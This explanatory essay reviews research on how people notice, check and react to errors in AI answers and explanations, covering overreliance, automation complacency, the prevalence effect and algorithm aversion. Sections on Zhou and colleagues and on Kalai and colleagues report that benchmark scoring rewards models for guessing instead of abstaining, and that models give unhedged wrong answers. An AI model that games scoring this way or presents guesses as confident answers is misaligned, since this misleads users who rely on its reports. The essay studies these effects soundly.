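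| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | — |

Overall, people with the explanation were right 74% of the time and people with the passages 73%, and the explanation took less than half the time. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they seldom hesitated over the wrong ones.

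Seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where it was right. If these effects stayed the same for a better or worse model, showing both sides would raise overall accuracy only when the single explanation was right less than 60% of the time. At 60%, the loss of 14 × 0.6 equals the gain of 21 × 0.4. ChatGPT's explanations were right more often than that. Showing both sides could still be worthwhile where accepting a false answer does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

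The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of explaining, because the single explanation included a verdict and the passages didn't. Some participants may have just copied the verdict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tests that effect by comparing an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation. The explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation and no sources, participants were right 78.2% of the time when the AI was right and 17.2% when it was wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have uncovered the error.

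*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and understanding in a different task. Its 28 participants predicted how a model would answer related questions. The model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Missing steps are harder to see than contradictions

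When participants in Si and colleagues' study correctly rejected a ChatGPT explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he is buried. A reader who knows nothing about Hughes can see that something is wrong, but the Torre answer contains no such contradiction.

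*Critical or Compliant?* shows how much the kind of flaw matters. Each of its 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgement about a pictured scene. The researchers took explanations that two annotators had checked and planted one flaw in most of them, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or the text. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

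Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless explanations. Their d′, a measure of detection that accounts for these false alarms, was about half as high for missing steps (about 0.75) as for contradictions (1.5) or invented details (1.4).

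A missing step, like an omission from a clinical note, is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail because it leaves nothing on the page for the reader to find. People also leave obvious steps out of ordinary conversation, so a reader may fill the gap without asking whether the missing premise is true. Some of the removed steps may have been too obvious to need stating. If so, participants were right not to object, and the 39.4% figure understates their ability.

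AI models had the same difficulty when the researchers asked them to check the explanations. Given the same general question as the human participants, one model found 31% of the missing steps. When the instructions defined the three kinds of flaw, it found 79% without raising more false alarms. The researchers didn't try this on people, but the result suggests that missing steps escape notice partly because people don't think to look for them. Omissions were also the most common flaw in six models' explanations that had no planted errors.

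An explanation's conclusion affected how readily people called its reasoning wrong. Half of the explanations ended in the verdict that the scenario's original annotators had chosen, and half in the opposite one. With the annotators' verdict, participants reported an error in 31% of the explanations with a missing step and 4% of the flawless ones. With the opposite verdict, these figures rose to 48% and 27%. Participants' ability to tell explanations with a missing step from flawless ones (d′) was no worse with the annotators' verdict, at about 1.3 compared with 0.6 for the opposite one. They apparently reported fewer errors with the annotators' verdict because they were less willing to call anything an error, not because they paid less attention. Each percentage comes from only about 100 people, so the d′ values are rough.

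Participants who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as those who had read a flawless explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for flawless explanations and 1.99 among people who noticed the flaw. They also agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who had read a flawless explanation (4.08 compared with 4.21). This fits the idea that an error barely reduces trust in the system when people don't notice it, although more trusting people may also be more likely to miss flaws.

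All of these flaws were in the reasoning behind a moral judgement, where readers can't look up the right answer. Omissions may be easier to notice in a recipe or a proof, where the reader has to use each step.

### People ask about what they don't know

A baseball historian would immediately reject "third" as Torre's rank. But the people most likely to ask where he ranks are those who don't know, as with students who use a chatbot tutor. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment often said they accepted an explanation because they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

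In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants could sometimes sense that a model's answer was shaky without knowing what was wrong with it, and this vague doubt did little to help them. They saw the model's answer to a question from a specialised subject, then gave their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model had been right only 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall, so their doubts had some basis. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time.

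Partial knowledge can also lead people to reject correct answers. When participants in Si and colleagues' study rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on personal knowledge or a guess (46.4% of cases). ChatGPT correctly judged as false a claim that inmates at Alcatraz could earn playing time in a music room, but one participant who had toured the prison seemed to remember such a room.

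None of these experiments assigned expertise at random. Experts also differ from other readers in confidence, motivation and habits of checking, so comparing the two groups can't show how much knowledge alone contributes. The Wikipedia passages come closest to an experimental test, because Si and colleagues chose at random who received them. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, the passages raised accuracy only from 49% to 54%.

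One likely reason is that ChatGPT had worked from the same passages. Its verdict was right 80.4% of the time when the passages contained all the evidence needed, and 67.6% of the time when they didn't. People who relied on the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. Missing evidence can therefore make a model's answer wrong and also keep the reader from noticing the error.

### Checking often costs more than it seems to be worth

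A reader who lacks knowledge can still look things up. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to do so by weighing costs and benefits, though not necessarily consciously. In a simple version of the argument, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

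Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that Torre's ranking is wrong, and a mistake would be as bad as losing ten minutes. Even a check that is certain to find the error is worth only half a minute, so a one-minute search isn't worthwhile. If something in the answer raised the reader's estimate to 30%, the search would be worth three minutes. A plausible error doesn't raise suspicion, so the estimate stays low even when the answer is wrong. People may also lower their estimate after a run of good answers, which is one way automation complacency can arise.

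Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more of the wrong ones in harder mazes, where checking took more work. Highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced this overreliance in the hardest mazes, but made no clear difference in the easier ones, which people could solve themselves without much trouble. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check.

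These results probably differ from the finding that ChatGPT's explanations increased overreliance because of what the reader can check. A wrong route through a maze crosses a wall, and anyone who follows the highlighted line can see where. ChatGPT's explanation of Torre's ranking mostly adds statements that the reader would have to look up. An explanation makes errors easier to notice if checking it takes less effort than checking the answer.

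In the maze study, people also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. Shaw and Nave reduced overreliance by combining payment with feedback, but couldn't tell which of the two had worked. The maze study gave no feedback during the main task, which suggests that payment can help by itself.

Si and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much time checking takes for each additional correct judgement. People who read the Wikipedia passages as well as ChatGPT's explanation took about 1.7 minutes longer per claim than people who read only the explanation. Their accuracy was the same when ChatGPT was right and 8 points higher when it was wrong, which happened for 22% of claims. They therefore made just under 2 more correct judgements per 100 claims, each requiring about an hour and a half of extra reading. The difference in accuracy was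 not statistically significant, so the true gain could be larger or nothing at all. Few people would think this a good use of their time for trivia, but they might for a drug dose.

Regular chatbot users interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) described a similar trade-off. They said they treated output as wrong until they had checked it, and some stopped using the chatbot for tasks where checking took too much effort. The study concludes that a chatbot saves time only if writing prompts and checking and fixing the output takes less work than doing the task the old way.

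In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that people looked at the citations for only one answer in ten. Their participants had little reason to care whether the answers were right, which may explain some of the difference, but people may also overstate how often they check.

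People who check only some of an AI's answers catch errors only if they pick the answers that contain them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded participants' clicks and searches while they used an AI that displayed its uncertainty in different ways. In one version, participants checked outside sources more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In another, a participant said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information", which a wrong answer can also seem to do.

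## Do errors become harder to notice as models improve?

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. The remaining errors may look more like correct answers, and people may check less once errors are rare. Experiments support the effect of rarity fairly well, though not in every setting. The evidence that errors have become more plausible is less direct, and the largest study covers models several generations old.

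### From no answer to a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT (up to the 2023 versions of GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA, and BigScience's BLOOM. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered multiple-choice science questions, and rearranged information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

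The researchers sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In an avoidant response, the model declines, makes an excuse or produces text that nobody could read as an answer. The "raw" models, which had only learned to continue text, often avoided questions. Developers trained some models further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. These models were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none.

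To measure this trade, Zhou and colleagues calculated how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of none:

incorrect ÷ (avoidant + incorrect)

Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. Of the 70 questions it didn't get right, it answered 20 wrongly, or 29%. If a newer model gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong, the share is 28 of 30, or 93%. These numbers are invented, but the share rose in this way as models grew and received more training. It can rise even if wrong answers become less common. For example, a model with 80 right, 2 avoided and 18 wrong has a share of 90%, although it makes fewer errors than the older model.

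Models made more errors as questions got harder, but the rate at which they avoided answering rarely rose to match.

In a second study, people labelled the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which people seldom marked a wrong answer as correct. They found one only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check. In the other tasks, people could tell when a question was hard but still often marked wrong answers to it as correct.

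This is good evidence that developers replaced obvious failures, such as gibberish, with wrong answers that users have to check to catch. It is weaker evidence that newer models' wrong answers are more plausible than older models' wrong answers, because the approval rates are broken down by question difficulty, not by model. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and still failed some easy ones, where people should have had the best chance of noticing errors. That pattern doesn't fit the idea that only subtle mistakes remain as models improve.

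The participants were mostly non-experts, and the study left out models that use outside tools or more elaborate reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues note that such models may behave differently.

### Why models still guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that the way developers train and test models discourages *abstention*, or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. After its initial training, a model can't distinguish some false statements from facts, so it will sometimes produce them. The usual tests then don't reward it for abstaining.

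Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost k points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

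*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and HLE (very hard expert questions). Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the tests that dominate leaderboards are scored. They think adding more tests of hallucination would not be enough, since a model could still climb the main rankings by guessing. Their argument explains why a developer who competes on these rankings would end up with a model that guesses, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from test scores rather than other causes, such as training on human approval.

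Models have improved since GPT-4. Axios reported in May 2026 that AI tools might be hallucinating less, and that companies had made answers more accurate by having models draw on relevant documents. But the wording of an answer is still a poor guide to whether it is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge.

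The published percentages imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would check 17 of them and find 11 of the 44 errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader who relied on hedging to identify the wrong one would succeed 56% of the time, little better than chance. With so many wrong answers, the questions were clearly harder than most everyday requests, so the error rate is a poor estimate of how often models are wrong in ordinary use.

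Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place they were about. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers. These errors are especially hard to notice because the answer may be correct for a different person or place than the one the user meant.

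None of this shows whether today's wrong answers are more plausible than those of 2023. To find out, researchers would have to collect the errors that old and new models make on the same questions and show both sets to the same people.

### People check less when errors are rare

The Axios article also raises the worry that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI became accurate enough. Psychologists studied this problem, called automation complacency, in aviation decades earlier. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

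For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When participants had nothing to do but monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks to do, as most people who use AI in their jobs do. The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't directly show that people catch fewer failures as a system gets better.

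Research on visual search tests the effect of rarity more directly. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of images. People missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found it among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

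Studies disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people answered faster when targets were rare and often realised just afterwards that they had missed one. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most misses to drifting attention.

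People also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and they also raised fewer false alarms than when the share was higher. This reluctance to report a target is partly sensible, as Peh and colleagues' formula for setting the criterion implies.

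Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the miss rate in the 10% condition rose, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is already more common. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, but according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms.

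People may miss a rare kind of error even when errors in general are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who often corrects a chatbot's dates might overlook its first wrong unit of measurement, though this is a guess based on a very different task.

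### Does rarity matter when an AI makes the errors?

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, made the visual search task more like working with an AI. Online workers looked for a perfect T among shapes with off-centre crossbars. A simulated AI drew a box around the T it had supposedly found. The AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group.

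When the AI boxed the wrong shape in an image without a T, workers could catch the error just by looking inside the box. They had to search the whole image to catch a real T that the AI had left unmarked. In the main experiment on accuracy, workers caught 94% of the false boxes and 66% of the unmarked Ts when the AI was right 70% of the time, but only 89% and 52% when it was right 90% of the time. They did significantly worse on false boxes with the 95% accurate AI than with the 50% accurate one. People can therefore miss even easily checked errors when errors are rare.

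Each worker in the 90% group saw only four errors of each kind, so these rates are imprecise. The later experiments used less carefully selected workers and didn't show a consistent effect of the AI's accuracy on how many of its errors people caught. In one, people caught fewer false boxes with the 70% accurate AI than with the more accurate ones. The workers also had little reason to care about the result.

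A study of programmers suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six tasks each with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, including 12 of 24 right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

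The difference was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round. If vigilance fades this quickly, one visible failure in a hundred tasks would do little to keep users alert.

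People can also be slow to notice when a system gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which a diagnostic AI became less reliable while physicians were using it. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned this without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Their average trust rating still fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have sensed a problem they didn't identify.

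### The recruiters with the better AI

Some people conclude that a worse AI can be the better assistant. The best-known evidence for this is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their maths, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew their AI's accuracy and practised with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted.

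Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. As in Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, a recruiter checks only when it seems worth the effort. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as having to check, the recruiter checks whenever the chance that the applicant is good lies between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI puts more applicants outside that range, and the recruiter then accepts its recommendation even when it is wrong. The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, so recruiters make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check every applicant, but they make some with a fairly good one.

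Real recruiters were far from perfect when they checked. Those without AI were right 72.3% of the time. The estimates for the two imperfect AIs, adjusted for differences between the recruiters, are these:

| | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per application, compared with about 20 seconds without AI | 10 seconds longer | 1.4 seconds shorter |
| Recommendations followed | 53% | 74% |
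| Correct decisions | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The difference in time was large and statistically clear. It arose because recruiters with the worse AI slowed down, not because those with the better AI sped up much. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

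Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would hold up in a repeat experiment, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. Collins also points out that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different percentages, so the wording may have affected how recruiters behaved.

Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI. Because they sometimes overrode it, they were right only about 74% of the time, which means they rejected more of its correct recommendations than its wrong ones. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put in more effort with an AI they know to be worse, but it does little to show that an employer should choose one.

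### A smaller share caught, but fewer errors missed

When errors become rarer, people may catch a smaller share of them but still miss fewer overall. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, or 35 targets per 1,000 images. When only 1% of images contained a target, they missed 30%, or 3 per 1,000 images.

The same can happen when more of the errors are plausible. Suppose an older model gives 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000 and a newer one gives 200, most of them plausible. All the numbers here are invented:

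| Per 10,000 answers | Older model | Newer model, people equally careful | Newer model, people less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring errors (share caught) | 600 (95%) | 20 (95%) | 20 (80%) |
| Plausible errors (share caught) | 400 (60%) | 180 (60%) | 180 (40%) |
| Share of all errors caught | 81% | 64% | 44% |
| Errors missed | 190 | 73 | 112 |

The share of errors people catch falls from 81% to 64% from the change in the mix of errors alone, and to 44% once people also check less. Yet people miss 112 errors instead of 190, because the error rate falls fivefold while the miss rate roughly triples, from 19% to 56%. The number missed falls as long as the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. If the newer model had only halved the number of errors, to 500, people would miss 280 at the same miss rate, and users would be worse off.

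In Matzen and colleagues' main experiment on accuracy, workers did better overall with the more accurate AI, even though they were worse at catching some of its errors. They were right on 80% of the images without AI, 87% with the 50% accurate AI, and 97% with the 95% accurate AI. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reaches a similar result by simulation. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted error rate of inexperienced staff on complex tasks fell from 41% to 9%. This result depends on the assumption, fitted to data on how people rely on AI, that staff would accept only slightly more of the AI's recommendations as it improved.

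These comparisons assume that the amount and importance of the work stay the same. But people may respond to a better model by using it more, or by giving it tasks where a mistake does more harm. In the invented example, the newer model's advantage disappears if people ask it 1.7 times as many questions, or if each missed error does 1.7 times as much harm. Users might not realize this, because the number of errors they notice falls from 810 to 88. If they judge the model by the errors they notice, it will seem about nine times as reliable, although the number they miss has fallen by less than half.

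## How does a noticed error change people's trust?

People usually trust a system less after seeing it make a mistake, and many stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are. Foolish mistakes may reduce trust more than reasonable ones do. An experiment with a parenting chatbot found a large difference, but a later experiment with an AI drawing tool found no clear difference.

### Watching a model make mistakes

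The best-known experiments on this question predate modern chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict real outcomes, such as how well business school applicants later did in the programme. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately from the same information. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

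In the first study, 361 people predicted where each student ranked among their classmates, on a scale of 0 to 100. Before choosing, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. A second group watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the true answers. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. The table combines the study's confidence ratings (1 to 5) with counts from *An example data analysis*, which reproduces the study's results from the original data.

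| What participants saw first | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Watching the model perform reduced the share of people who chose it from nearly two thirds to about a quarter. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make people any less willing to bet on themselves, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. In the group that saw both, participants' forecasts were off by 26.7 points on average and the model's by 23.1. Participants would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 using their own.

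The other four studies tested whether the aversion held under different conditions. It appeared under three payment rules. It also appeared in two studies where 1,446 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The second of those studies repeated the first with a larger sample because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In the last study, people chose between the model and another participant, and those who had watched the model were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

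Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected too much of it. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15, and the true number was 6. Practice also halved people's expectations of themselves, from about 17 states to 8, when they actually ranked about 2 correctly. On this measure, people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's. They still applied a double standard, because their general confidence fell clearly for the model but hardly at all for themselves. Even people who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human.

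The researchers gave participants the true answer each time, so participants didn't have to find any of these errors themselves. The effect therefore can't arise from errors that nobody notices. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms much more willingly when they don't see the errors. This fits the results of *Critical or Compliant?*, in which readers who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as readers of a flawless explanation did.

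### What makes people so unforgiving?

Some researchers think people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", in which people take any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate. The airline study only partly supports this. Participants did have far too optimistic expectations. But even among people who thought the model had a better chance than they did of making a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had watched it bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

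People also tend to assume that an algorithm will keep making the same mistake. Participants in the forecasting studies rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that they avoid it less when told that an algorithm can learn.

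A third possibility is that people dislike having to accept a forecast they think is wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants how far off a model's forecasts were on average, then let some of them adjust the forecasts. In a task about students' test scores, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In a later study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 68% when they could move them by just 2 points, and 71% when they could move them by 10.

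Those participants knew the model was imperfect but hadn't seen it fail. In a final study, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts and then learned how far off the results were. Only the group that had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after this feedback, although their forecasts were the most accurate. For the next round, 12% of that group chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts.

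Chatbot users can usually edit an answer or ask again, so they are more like the people who could adjust the forecasts than those who had to accept them. Experiments with fixed forecasts may therefore overstate how quickly chatbot users give up after a mistake. However, none of these experiments tested chatbots, and a user who can't tell what is wrong with an answer has little idea what to adjust.

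### Do people prefer algorithms to begin with?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to contradict all this. In one of their six experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some heard that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

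weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's.

The two results are compatible. People who guessed the weight saw one piece of advice and no record of mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' control group hadn't seen any mistakes either, and 65% of them chose the model. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it showed a general dislike of algorithms. Part of the confusion comes from how researchers use the term "algorithm aversion". According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*,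 some use it only when the algorithm is recognisably the better choice, while others use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms.

Later research mostly supports the narrower claim that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that Prahl and Van Swol found this in 2017. It also summarises a 2020 review in which Burton and colleagues list false expectations and a lack of perceived control among five causes of aversion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which people's preference for algorithms weakened as they learned more about the adviser's performance. However, Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

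Appreciation also has limits that don't involve errors. It weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

### Why one failure can outweigh several successes

Trust tends to fall further after a failure than it rises after a success. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. A few confidently wrong answers seriously damaged their trust, which recovered slowly.

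One reason is that people usually expect success. If someone thinks a system has a chance s of getting the next task right, and revises that opinion by the rules of probability, then on average

fall after a failure ÷ rise after a success = s ÷ (1 − s)

The expected rises and falls in trust have to cancel out, because someone who expects to think better of the system after the next task should already think better of it.

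In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants on average gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a maths problem, and a randomly chosen person 64%. The formula implies that one failure by ChatGPT should move opinion four times as far as one success (0.8 ÷ 0.2), compared with about 1.8 times for a person. A strong reaction to an AI's mistake may therefore reflect high expectations rather than prejudice against machines. The formula doesn't justify the choice of people who watched a model beat them at forecasting and then bet on themselves.

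When people expect a system to fail, a success should affect their trust more than a failure. How far trust falls should therefore depend on which task the system failed.

### Failing an easy task

Researchers suspected long before chatbots that mistakes on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with an automated aid. For some people the aid missed easy targets, and for others it missed difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where its help would have been most useful. But people can often see that an aid has missed an easy target, so some of the difference may come from noticing more of its errors.

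Similarly, a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues describe, found that people judged a predictive model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with their *ability model*. People assume that an AI has a single level of ability in a subject such as maths, just as designers of school tests assume that a student does. In this model, more able test-takers do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. Weak students occasionally fail easy problems but strong students almost never do, so failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability.

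Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. These invented numbers give its chance of success:

- A strong AI gets 96% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right.
- A weak AI gets 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks right.

By Bayes' rule, if the AI fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20), or 17%. If it fails a hard task, the chance is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.80), or 33%. The last column of the table shows how these chances affect what the user expects on the next hard task.

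| What the user sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected chance of success on the next hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Fails an easy task | 17% | 27% |
| Fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Succeeds on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| Succeeds on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Failing an easy task lowers the user's opinion of the AI about twice as much as failing a hard one (33 points compared with 17). Succeeding at an easy task barely raises it, because both kinds of AI would probably have succeeded.

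This is sensible reasoning if the same tasks are hard for people and for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call the assumption that they are *human projection*, and express it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0, people correctly judge what is hard for the AI, and when λ is 1, they assume that exactly the same things are hard for the AI as for people.

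The assumption was wrong for the AI in the maths experiment, an August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, compared with 67% for the average adult, and it failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. Its failure on an easy problem was therefore no better a guide to its overall ability than its failure on a hard one. Newer models are much better at maths, so this result shows how people can misjudge an AI rather than what today's models get wrong.

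Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. To see how participants reacted to evidence, Dreyfuss and Raux asked them to estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, told them whether that answer was right, and then asked for the estimate again.

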